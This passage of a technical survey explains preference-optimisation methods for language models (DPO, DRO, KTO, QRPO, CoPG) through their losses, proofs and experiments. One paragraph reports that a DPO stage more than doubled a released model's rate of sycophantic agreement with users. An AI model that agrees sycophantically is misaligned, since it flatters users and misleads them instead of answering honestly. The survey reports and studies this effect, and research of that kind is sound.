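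The dialogue experiment used a public Anthropic dataset of 170,000 conversations and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the preferred answers in the dataset. It roughly matched sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest, which takes much more computation. The experiment provided no useful comparison with PPO, because the publicly available PPO model did no better than the untuned one. These experiments gave evidence that a supervised loss could compete with reinforcement learning on small models, but they could not show which was better in general, since PPO's results depend heavily on its implementation.

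### DPO in released models

Researchers took a few months to adopt DPO, partly because it needs unusually low learning rates. Lambert dates its breakthrough to Zephyr-β in October 2023, and lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3 and Nemotron-4 340B among the models that followed. Reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checkers has since become the main way to train reasoning, but several technical reports from 2025 and 2026 still describe a DPO stage, usually before the reinforcement learning.

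The Allen Institute for AI publishes its procedures in the most detail. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. The developers tried five learning rates for DPO, between $8 \times 10^{-7}$ and $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$, and found $2 \times 10^{-6}$ best. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) gives the full recipe for the smallest model in the series, which has one billion parameters. It was trained for one pass over 378,301 pairs at $\beta=5$. This value is high because this version of the loss divides each response's log-ratio by its length. For a 250-token response, it is equivalent to $\beta=0.02$ without the division. Repeating the run took 8.6 hours on two H100 processors.

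*Olmo 3* (2025) instead presents DPO as a way to gain capabilities, including reasoning, that further imitation would not add. Its developers build the pairs using "delta learning", the idea that the contrast within a pair matters more than the quality of either response. Lambert reports that the preferred responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, and that the developers of SmolLM3 independently chose the same pairing. No person compares the responses, and the larger model's is always preferred, so the preferences are close to certain by construction, which is the situation Azar and colleagues warned about.

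Training on such data can have unintended effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose DPO data combined 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs chosen with the help of GPT-4.1 and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled during the DPO stage, and later reinforcement learning did not reverse the increase. Training on the delta-learning pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the GPT-4.1 pairs alone.

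Mistral uses DPO for the more traditional purpose of matching human preferences. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), the instruction-following versions of its 3-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models are trained with an online form of DPO, in which the current policy generates two responses to each prompt and a reward model compares them. Mistral's developers found that this improved agreement with human preferences significantly over offline DPO and helped reduce responses that never end. Instead of using a hard label, they weight the two possible outcomes by the reward model's probability $p$ that a response is the better one. The loss for a pair then has its minimum at $\Delta=\log(p/(1-p))/\beta$, which is finite unless the reward model is completely certain. Soft labels therefore also address the near-certainty problem while keeping the logistic loss.

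*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent example from the chipmaker AMD, which used DPO with delta learning between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning and released the model's weights after each stage. The model has 16 billion parameters but activates only 2.8 billion for each token, choosing among specialised sub-networks. During DPO, the developers switched off the mechanisms that balance the load between these sub-networks so that the choice of sub-network would drift less.

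DPO can also correct specific faults in a model's behaviour. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from NVIDIA, reports an experiment on a model that sometimes tried to call software tools when none were available. A small amount of DPO training, on data built from 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 multiple-choice science questions, cut the rate of these calls from 1.25% to zero in one test and also raised accuracy.

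Other developers skip the stage. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) goes directly from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It needs no preference data because a program can check the answer to every training prompt. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trains for open-ended quality, which a program cannot check in this way, but it uses reinforcement learning against a reward model so that the feedback applies to the policy's own responses rather than to a fixed dataset.

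## Learning from single rated responses: DRO and KTO

Chatbot users usually see one response at a time, and any feedback they leave is about that response. A ranked pair takes more work, because a model has to generate a second response to the same prompt and a reader, usually a paid one, has to compare the two. Richemond and colleagues argue that single ratings are therefore cheaper and far more plentiful. They also expect rankings to become harder to collect as models improve, since choosing between two strong answers is difficult. Some feedback has no natural pairs, as in *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), which describes language-model agents in a simulated New York City. Each agent's whole sequence of actions is rated either desirable or undesirable, so DPO would need a rule for choosing which sequences to compare.

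A single rating is harder to learn from because it depends on both the quality of the response and the difficulty of the prompt. Suppose a thumbs-up is worth 1, a thumbs-down is worth 0 and $\beta=1$. On an easy prompt, 90% of the reference policy's responses earn a thumbs-up, and on a hard prompt 10% do. The soft values $V$ are then 0.935 for the easy prompt and 0.159 for the hard one. Since the optimal log-ratio is $(r-V)/\beta$, a thumbs-up should raise a response's probability by 7% on the easy prompt and by 132% on the hard one. A thumbs-down should cut it by 61% on the easy prompt and by 15% on the hard one.

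In a ranked pair, $V(x)$ cancels because both responses share it. With a single response it doesn't cancel, so a method needs a value for $V(x)$. DRO learns $V$ with a second network. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses one estimate for a whole batch of prompts, and quantile reward policy optimisation (QRPO) changes the reward so that $V$ has a known value.

### The DRO loss

DRO squares the error in the consistency equation and averages it over the data:

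$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}}(\pi,V)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\mu(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\left(r(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

Each training example is a prompt, a response and a number rating the response. The sampling distribution $\mu$ can be unknown, because the loss never uses a response's probability under $\mu$.

Richemond and colleagues prove that the pair $(\pi^*,V^*)$ of the optimal policy and its soft value minimises this loss, and that it is the only minimiser if $\mu$ can produce exactly the responses that the reference policy can. The loss is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero at $(\pi^*,V^*)$. Any other minimiser must also have zero loss, so it satisfies the consistency equation on every response that $\mu$ can produce. By assumption, these are all the responses the reference policy can produce.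 Because probabilities must sum to one, only $(\pi^*,V^*)$ satisfies the equation on all of them.

The condition on $\mu$ is hard to meet. A language model's softmax gives every string some positive probability, so the source of the data would have to be able to produce any string. Human writers cannot do this, and neither can a model whose sampler discards unlikely tokens.

DRO can also fail to learn from a finite dataset. If every prompt appears only once, the loss is zero when $V(x)$ equals the recorded reward and the policy stays at the reference. DRO can therefore learn from such data only if the value network predicts ratings from what similar prompts have in common, rather than memorising each one.

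### The DRO-V algorithm

Richemond and colleagues call their main version DRO-V, where the V stands for the value network. Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, $\varphi$ for the value network's, and $\ell$ for the log-ratio. For one example, the two gradients are

$$\nabla_\varphi\mathcal{L}=\big(V_\varphi(x)-r+\beta\ell\big)\,\nabla_\varphi V_\varphi(x),$$

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\left[\big(r-V_\varphi(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell^2\right].$$

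The value gradient is ordinary regression. For a fixed policy, the best value is the average regularised reward of the responses in the data,

$$V^\pi(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[r(x,y)-\beta\ell(x,y)\big].$$

One term of the policy gradient resembles reinforcement learning with a baseline, and the other comes from a penalty on the squared log-ratio. This penalty is averaged over stored responses, so its gradient matches the KL penalty's only when those responses come from the current policy.

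Training starts with the policy equal to the reference and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts, responses and rewards from the fixed dataset.
2. Compute each response's log-probability under the policy and the reference, and the value network's output.
3. Move the policy against its gradient, divided by $\beta$.
4. Move the value network against its own gradient.

Richemond and colleagues divide by $\beta$ in the third step because it worked better in their experiments. They suspect the loss is much more sensitive to one set of parameters than to the other. After the division, the penalty term is $\frac{\beta}{2}\nabla_\theta\ell^2$. The pseudocode in their paper has $\frac12$ instead of $\frac{\beta}{2}$, which is correct only when $\beta=1$.

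### When the value is wrong

$V$ appears in the policy gradient where a variance-reducing baseline would, but when training on stored responses, an error in $V$ changes the policy that training converges to.

To find out how, hold $V$ at some wrong value and minimise the loss over policies alone. A Lagrange multiplier keeps the probabilities summing to one, and the resulting policy $\pi_V$ satisfies

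$$r(x,y)-V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_V(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_V(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}\big(V^{\pi_V}(x)-V(x)\big).$$

The left side is the remaining error for a response. It is largest where the response's probability under the policy is high compared with its frequency in the data.

The three-response problem, with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, shows the effect. Here $\beta=0.5$ and the data distribution is $\mu=(0.1,0.2,0.7)$, so the worst response is the most common.

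| V held at | Best | Middle | Worst | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35, the average reward in the data | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 2.018 |
| 2.125, the soft value | 0.705 | 0.26 | 0.035 | 2.125 |
| 2.5, the highest reward | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 2.096 |

Using the average reward in the data as the baseline $V$, a natural choice, makes the middle response slightly more likely than the best one. When $V$ is too low, the target probabilities add up to more than one, so the model cannot match them all. The largest miss is on the best response, which is rare in the data and so contributes little to the average loss. When $V$ is too high, the targets add up to less than one, and the leftover probability goes wherever it raises the loss least. In a real language model, that can mean responses that never appear in the dataset, which the loss does not penalise.

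Richemond and colleagues also bound the damage. For every response,

$$\left|\log\frac{\pi_V(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}\right|\le\frac{2}{\beta}\,\max_{y'}\left|\big(V^{\pi_V}(x)-V(x)\big)\left(1-\frac{\pi_V(y'\mid x)}{\mu(y'\mid x)}\right)\right|.$$

The right side multiplies the error in $V$ by the mismatch between the policy and the data. It is zero if $V$ fits the policy or if the policy and the data distribution coincide. In the first row of the table, the bound is 3.15 and the largest actual error is 1.45. For long responses the ratio $\pi_V/\mu$ can be very large, so the bound is small only when $V$ is very accurate or the data closely resemble the policy's own responses.

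A corollary relevant to KTO is that a single constant can replace the value network and still recover $\pi^*$ if $V^{\pi^*}(x)$ is the same for all prompts.

### KTO and its reference point

KTO does not start from the KL-regularised objective. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, derive it from prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people value uncertain outcomes. People judge an outcome $z$ as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point $z_0$, and losses weigh more. Tversky and Kahneman fitted this value function to people's choices between monetary gambles:

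$$v(z)=\begin{cases}(z-z_0)^{0.88}&\text{if } z\ge z_0\\-2.25\,(z_0-z)^{0.88}&\text{if } z<z_0.\end{cases}$$

With these median parameters, and ignoring how people distort probabilities, someone who could lose $100 on a coin toss would accept the bet only if they could win at least about $251.

To adapt this to language models, Ethayarajh and colleagues use the log-ratio $\ell$ as the outcome. The reference point is the average log-ratio over everything the policy might write, which is the KL divergence from the reference model. They replace the power function with the logistic function $\sigma$, because the exponent makes training numerically unstable. The loss is

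$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y-v(x,y)\big],\qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\ell-z_0)\big)&\text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\ell)\big)&\text{if } y \text{ is undesirable,}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the two kinds of example, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever applies. Training treats $z_0$ as a constant and does not differentiate through it.

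If $z_0$ were exact for each prompt, the soft value $V$ would cancel. At the optimal policy, $\beta\ell=r-V$, and $\beta z_0$ is the average of this quantity over the policy's responses, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-V$. The difference $\beta\ell-\beta z_0$ is therefore the response's reward minus the policy's average reward on that prompt.

Computing $z_0$ exactly would require new samples from the policy, which are slow to generate. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt and averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs. It uses this average, or zero if the average is negative, for every example in the batch. Ethayarajh and colleagues avoid the matched responses because people have often picked them for being especially good or bad, which makes their log-ratios unrepresentative. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased. Because the whole batch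 shares it, it also cannot correct for differences in difficulty between prompts. Richemond and colleagues describe KTO as assuming a constant partition function across the batch, which is the special case in their corollary.

KTO's curve also changes which examples affect training most. With $u=\beta(\ell-z_0)$, the gradient for a response is proportional to $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$, which is 0.25 at $u=0$ and falls to 0.045 at $u=\pm3$. DPO gives almost full weight to a badly misordered pair, whereas KTO gives very little to a response labelled desirable that the policy has made much less likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this can help when the label is wrong, but risks underfitting when the label is right and the example is merely hard.

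The KTO loss sets no finite target for the log-ratio. Suppose a share $p$ of users like a response, the two weights are equal, and $z_0$ is fixed. Up to a constant, the expected loss is then $-(2p-1)\lambda\,\sigma(u)$. For any $p$ above one half, this loss keeps falling as the log-ratio rises, so KTO pushes the log-ratio up whether 51% or 99% of users like the response, only more slowly at 51%. KTO therefore does not in general converge to the solution of the KL-regularised problem.

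Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this majority rule an advantage of KTO when feedback is contradictory. DPO at $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the reference model's odds of a response that 60% of people prefer by 58, so the minority's choice remains more likely if the reference model favours it by more than 58 to 1. But this is what the KL penalty is for, and it would do nothing if it never outweighed the feedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues also concede that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

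### The case for KTO

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO mostly on preference data that they split into single responses, labelling each winner desirable and each loser undesirable. They trained Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models of 7 to 30 billion on three public datasets, and GPT-4 compared the outputs with responses from the fine-tuning data. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was about as good as DPO at every size. Without it, KTO did better on the Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while DPO's responses became much longer and sometimes included whole invented conversations. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models.

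The largest gap between KTO and DPO came from tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral derivative on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which a language model rates several responses to each prompt. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, the model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. Training KTO on only one response per prompt, which removed all pairing and half the data, lowered its score only to 50.0%.

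Real feedback can also be imbalanced between desirable and undesirable examples. In another test, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate, and KTO still outperformed DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. They advise choosing the weights so that desirable examples have between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones, or a lower ratio where avoiding harm matters more than giving good answers.

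On the OpenAssistant dataset, KTO with one response per prompt beat the fine-tuning targets 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO, but each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the result is weaker than it first appears. Most of the KTO paper's comparisons also used DPO's default learning rate for every method. The researchers later found that KTO works best at 2 to 10 times DPO's rate, so those runs may understate KTO's performance.

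The shape of the value function appears to matter more than the reference point. Removing $z_0$ lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5% to 49.5%. Replacing the S-shaped curve with $\log\sigma$, which never stops penalising badly fitted examples, lowered it to 42.5%. A straight line gave about the same GSM8K score but reduced accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 52.6% to 6.1%. KTO's success is therefore only partly evidence that a batch-level estimate is a good substitute for $V$.

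The authors recommend KTO when feedback is naturally binary, and especially when one label is much more common than the other. For ranked pairs, they expect DPO to do better if the rankings are clean and consistent, and KTO if they are noisy. *CONSCIENTIA* cites naturally binary feedback as a reason for choosing KTO, but does not test the choice by comparing KTO with DPO or PPO.

### DRO-V against KTO

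Richemond and colleagues compared DRO-V with KTO on UltraFeedback, using T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters that had already been instruction-tuned. They rescaled the rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1. They trained the smaller model for 40,000 steps and the larger for 20,000, with 32 examples per step, and saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps. For each method, they kept the checkpoint that did best against the starting model. They used PaLM 2, a Google language model, to judge the final responses on five sets of 1,000 prompts.

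| Comparison | 770M parameters | 3B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V beats the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO beats the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V beats KTO | 63.4% ± 1.0 | 57.5% ± 0.8 |

DRO-V won at both model sizes, though by a smaller margin on the larger one. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect the lead to persist in models ten or a hundred times larger.

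The remaining tests used the 770-million-parameter model. The regularisation strength had a large effect on both methods:

| Win rate against the starting model | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO-V | 70.5% | 78.9% | 76.6% |
| KTO | 63.5% | 61.9% | 67.5% |

KTO did best at the highest value tried, so a higher one might have narrowed the gap. DRO-V was less sensitive to its learning rates. Its win rate stayed between 78.4% and 78.9% when both rates were raised together from $5\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-4}$, but dropped to 73.7% at $10^{-5}$. Training the value network faster than the policy helped very slightly.

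Using separate networks for the policy and the value mattered much more. In runs of 10,000 steps, two networks with values that varied within a batch beat the starting model 76.6% of the time. Two networks with a single value for the whole batch won 72.1% of the time, 4.5 points less. With one network, the win rates were only 55.5% and 57.6% respectively. That network used the policy's own logits as value outputs, which is a much cruder form of sharing than adding a small value head to a common base. The authors did not report testing a value head. They also tried DRO-P, a version with no value network that penalises the variance of the regularised reward across a batch. It improved on the starting model but did worse than DRO-V.

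This is weak evidence that DRO is generally better than KTO, because it comes from one dataset and small encoder–decoder models, a design that few current chatbots use. The data also suited DRO better than logs of user feedback would, because the same prompt could appear with several responses, which helps a value network distinguish a hard prompt from a bad answer.

Richemond and colleagues also adapted the KTO baseline. They labelled a response desirable if its reward was above the average of its batch, a threshold that ignores the difficulty of the prompt. This labelling also gave KTO only one bit of information per response, while DRO-V received the full score. They tuned KTO's $\beta$ but report no search over its learning rate, although Ethayarajh and colleagues found KTO most sensitive to that setting. The experiments include no pairwise method such as DPO, so they do not show how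 much quality a developer would lose by collecting ratings instead of rankings. Richemond and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments are limited in scale and number of tasks.

### Tests of DRO by other researchers

Few other groups have tested DRO. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most informative comparison, using DRO as a baseline for a token-level successor. Ji, Liu and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each mathematics problem from three 7-billion-parameter models and labelled each response correct or incorrect. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, when each model always picks its most likely next token. Rejection sampling here means supervised training on only the correct responses.

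| Model and test | Before training | Rejection sampling | DPO | KTO | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1, GSM8K | 39.7 | 53.6 | 63.5 | 50.5 | 62.9 |
| Gemma 1.1, MATH | 17.0 | 21.7 | 23.2 | 18.6 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2, GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2, MATH | 53.7 | 57.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM8K | 76.6 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH | 58.6 | 71.4 | 68.2 | 61.3 | 66.9 |

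DRO beat KTO in five of the six rows and was usually within two points of DPO. This comparison is fairer than the original one because both single-response methods learned from the same information, binary labels. But its training settings are less fair to KTO, because Ji and colleagues reused DPO's, with learning rates of $5\times10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$. Ethayarajh and colleagues now recommend starting at $5\times10^{-6}$, which is 50 to 100 times higher, so KTO's poor results on Gemma may be due more to slow training than to its loss.

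Plain rejection sampling beat DPO, KTO and DRO on MATH with the Qwen2.5 model, which had first been tuned on 4,096 long worked solutions. The value network also made DRO slower. On eight A100 processors, DRO took about 6 hours, compared with 4 for DPO and KTO. On the Qwen2.5 model, it took about 10 hours, compared with 8 for the other two.

Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, tested DRO on a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. DRO and DPO reached a more limited range of rewards than CoPG and the paper's own method, ShiQ. The test used the variance form of DRO, which has no value network, so it provides little evidence about DRO-V. Two of the ShiQ authors had also worked on the original DRO paper.

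### QRPO and a soft value known in advance

A third approach avoids both the value network and the batch estimate. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out that the partition function $Z$, an average over the reference policy's responses, depends only on how the rewards of those responses are distributed. Estimating $Z$ from samples is impractical at common settings. They calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and $\beta=0.1$, a usable estimate needs about $10^{40}$ samples. But if the reward distribution had a simple known form, $Z$ could be computed by integration.

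QRPO gives it such a form by replacing each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher:

$$r_q(x,y)=\Pr_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y')\le r(x,y)\big].$$

If the original rewards vary continuously, the quantiles of the reference policy's own responses are uniform between 0 and 1. This holds for every prompt, however easy or hard. Therefore

$$Z_q=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big),\qquad V_q=\beta\log Z_q\approx 1+\beta\log\beta,$$

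where the approximation is for small $\beta$. The loss is DRO's squared error with a constant in place of the value network:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r_q(x,y)-V_q-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right].$$

At $\beta=0.1$, $V_q$ is 0.77, so the optimal policy raises the probability of any response above the 77th percentile and lowers that of the rest. The very best responses become ten times as likely, while a median response falls to about 7% of its original probability. The paper relates this optimum to sampling $1/\beta+1$ responses (11 in this case) from the reference and keeping the best.

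If a judge always picks the response with the higher reward, a response's quantile is also its win rate against the reference policy. QRPO therefore has the same optimum as IPO with such a judge and with opponents drawn from the reference policy. Both methods use which of two rewards is higher and discard how far apart they are. When rewards take only a few values, the quantiles are not uniformly distributed. In the three-response problem at $\beta=0.5$, the quantiles are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, and the formula that assumes a uniform distribution gives a soft value of 0.58 instead of the true 0.74. Matrenok and colleagues provide a separate calculation of $Z$ for such cases.

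To estimate a training response's quantile, the developer samples between 1 and 20 responses per prompt from the reference model before training, scores them, and counts how many score no higher than the training response. With one sample the estimate is always 0 or 1, but it is right on average, which is what a squared loss requires. These scores must come from the same source as those in the training data. A reward model or a set of program tests can score new responses, but a log of users' thumbs-up ratings cannot, so QRPO does not solve the problem of learning from user feedback alone.

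Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods, using Llama 8B and Mistral 7B. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that corrects for length, QRPO raised the Llama model's win rate to 50.6% with one dataset and 49.8% with UltraFeedback, compared with 47.7% and 39.4% for DPO. QRPO's lead on Mistral was at most about two points, and the two methods tied at 38.8% when Mistral was trained on UltraFeedback. QRPO needed only one to three reference samples per prompt for these results. More samples helped when the training responses came from the reference model itself, but made little difference when they came from a stronger model.

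The same researchers also trained the Llama model on LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes. The average pass rate rose from 20.9% to 32.7% with QRPO (standard deviation 1.0 points) and to 30.2% with DPO (1.4 points). They left out DRO, which had no public implementation and needs a value network, and KTO, which they considered too far from the KL-regularised objective. No published experiment compares all three ways of handling the missing soft value on the same data.

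QRPO has since been used at a larger scale. *Apertus* (2025) describes a family of open multilingual models from a Swiss collaboration that includes EPFL, Matrenok and colleagues' university. It reports that QRPO was about equal to DPO at 8 billion parameters and better at 70 billion. The developers adopted a length-normalised version for both models.

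## Learning from scored pairs: Contrastive Policy Gradient

Methods that train on one response at a time have to learn, estimate or fix the soft value $V(x)$. DPO and IPO avoid this by comparing two responses, but they use only which one is preferred. When every response has a numerical score, a pairwise loss can cancel $V(x)$ and still use how much the two scores differ. Flet-Berliac and colleagues built contrastive policy gradient (CoPG) on this idea.

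### What a ranking leaves out

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between feedback on which response is better and feedback on how much better it is. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the size of a reward gap shows only in how often people disagree, so measuring it takes many judgements of the same two responses. If the gap is 0.5, 62% of people prefer the better response, and estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 425 independent judgements. A reward model gives both scores at once. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves that with noise-free rewards, learning from reward differences converges faster than DPO, because it avoids the randomness of preference labels.

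Some rewards do not come from preferences. Flet-Berliac and colleagues mention unit tests and textual entailment, and argue that human preferences are expensive to collect and cannot measure everything. Suppose three programs pass ten, nine and none of their ten unit tests. A ranking treats the first program's win over the second the same as its win over the third, although the margins are one test and ten. Two programs that both pass nine tests produce no ranking, but their equal scores are still informative because the optimal policy gives equally rewarded responses the same log-ratio.

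Using the gap between scores requires a scale on which the size of the gap is meaningful. Stretching the top of the scale changes the optimal policy, even though it leaves the ranking the same. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss has a natural unit, since a gap of one corresponds to a 73% probability that the higher-scored response is preferred. A judge's rating from 1 to 10 has no such unit, and the step from 8 to 9 may represent a larger or smaller improvement than the step from 4 to 5.

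### The CoPG loss

Take two responses to the same prompt, $y$ and $y'$, with rewards $r$ and $r'$ and log-ratios $\ell$ and $\ell'$. Neither has to be the winner. CoPG maximises the average of

$$G(y,y')=\Big[\big(r-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\ell\big)-\big(r'-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\ell'\big)\Big]\,(\ell-\ell').$$

The first factor is a difference between two regularised rewards, except that the penalty has half its usual strength. The second is the margin $\Delta=\ell-\ell'$. The product is large when the response with the higher reward also has the higher log-ratio. Multiplying out and completing the square gives

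$$G=(r-r')\Delta-\frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2=\frac{(r-r')^2}{2\beta}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\big(r-r'-\beta\Delta\big)^2.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. Maximising $G$ is therefore the same as minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoPG}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big((r-\beta\ell)-(r'-\beta\ell')\big)^2\Big],$$

the squared difference between two regularised rewards, now with the penalty at full strength. The half in $G$ is there because differentiating $\Delta^2$ produces a factor of two. The pseudocode in the paper uses the squared form, which needs only two scores and the four log-probabilities that DPO also uses.

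For a single pair, the loss is zero when $\Delta=(r-r')/\beta$. In the problem with three responses worth 2.5, 2 and 1, at $\beta=0.5$, the target is 3 for the best and worst responses, 1 for the best and middle, and 2 for the middle and worst. The first target is the sum of the other two, so one policy can meet all three. IPO sets the same target for every pair, so its policy can only fit them approximately.

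*Trinity-RFT* (2025), which describes a software framework for reinforcement learning on language models, derives the same method more directly by writing the consistency equation for two responses and setting the left-hand sides equal. It also notes that both responses to a prompt have to be in the same micro-batch, the small portion of a batch that the hardware processes at once, which complicates the training system.

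### Why the optimum is exact

Flet-Berliac and colleagues prove that $\pi^*$ is the only policy that minimises the loss, provided the two responses come independently from distributions $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ that can produce exactly the responses the reference policy can. The two distributions can differ from each other and from the policy, and the method does not require knowing the probabilities they assign.

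The proof resembles the one for DRO. The loss is zero at $\pi^*$, so any other minimiser must also have zero loss. This means that the two responses in every pair that can occur have equal regularised rewards. Because the draws are independent, any two responses can form a pair. The regularised reward must therefore be the same for every response to the prompt, and only $\pi^*$ has this property.

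The argument also works under the weaker condition that a chain of pairs connects any two responses. Comparing every possible response with one fixed answer would be enough.

Real datasets do not meet even this condition. If a prompt has only one pair of responses, the loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities but not their sum. CoPG does avoid the problem DRO has on such sparse data, where the value network memorises the rewards. CoPG has no adjustable number for each prompt, so a pair with unequal scores always moves the policy away from the reference.

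### The gradient and its baseline

Write $R=r-\beta\ell$ and $R'=r'-\beta\ell'$ for the two regularised rewards. The gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla G=(R-R')\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)+(R'-R)\,\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x).$$

The first term is a policy-gradient update for $y$, with the regularised reward of $y'$ as its baseline. The second term is the same update with $y$ and $y'$ swapped. An update therefore makes the response with the higher regularised reward more likely and the other less likely, in proportion to the difference. For the best and worst responses in the example, the difference is 1.5 at the start of training. It falls to 0.5 when the margin reaches 2 and to zero at 3. At a margin of 4 it is −0.5, so the update reduces the margin.

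Averaged over many pairs, the baseline for a response from $\mu_1$ is the mean regularised reward under $\mu_2$, and vice versa. With off-policy data, most baselines change which policy training converges to, but this one leads to the correct policy because it changes along with the policy being trained. If both responses in the example come from $\mu=(0.1,0.2,0.7)$, the baseline starts at 1.35, the average reward in the data. Fixing DRO's value at 1.35 gave a poor policy, but CoPG's baseline changes with the log-ratios and equals the soft value, 2.125, at the optimum.

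CoPG avoids importance sampling by using a baseline equal to $V$, one of the two options that Cao, Yuan and Xie's theorem allows. At the optimum, every response has a regularised reward of $V$, so either response in a pair gives the correct baseline for the other. CoPG needs no probabilities under $\mu$, no clipping and no value network. When both responses come from the current policy, the expected update is the ordinary policy gradient, up to a factor of two.

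The gradient for each pair is also zero at the optimum, which is not true of DPO. For example, if two responses have a reward gap of 0.5 and DPO has already reached the optimal policy, a label favouring the better response still widens the margin with a weight of 0.38, and a label favouring the worse one narrows it with a weight of 0.62. These updates cancel only on average, over many labels.

### The bandit test

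Flet-Berliac and colleagues first tested CoPG on the three-response problem, which is a bandit problem (a single-step decision). They collected 10,000 pairs, drawing one response in each pair from $\mu_1=(0.1,0.2,0.7)$ and the other from $\mu_2=(0.05,0.05,0.9)$. On average, 6,450 of these pairs contain the same response twice and have no effect on training, and only about 150 compare the best response with the middle one.

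They trained each method for 100 passes over the data at $\beta=0.5$ and measured regret, which is the optimal value of the KL-regularised objective minus the value the policy reached. The uniform starting policy has a regret of 0.292.

- CoPG reached zero regret.
- The policy gradient without a baseline increased the regret, leaving the policy worse than at the start.
- The policy gradient with a value baseline, the policy's exact expected reward, improved the policy but settled on a biased solution.
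- IPO, with preferences sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, also settled on a biased solution.

With the value baseline, the expected update is zero at probabilities of about 0.81, 0.17 and 0.02, compared with 0.705, 0.26 and 0.035 at the optimum, and the regret is only about 0.015. On this problem, using a reasonable baseline instead of none matters far more than replacing it with the right one, although the error could be larger with more responses or more heavily skewed data. IPO's bias comes mostly from using the same $\beta$ for win rates as for rewards, and a lower $\beta$ would have removed nearly all of it.

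### Tests on summarisation and dialogue

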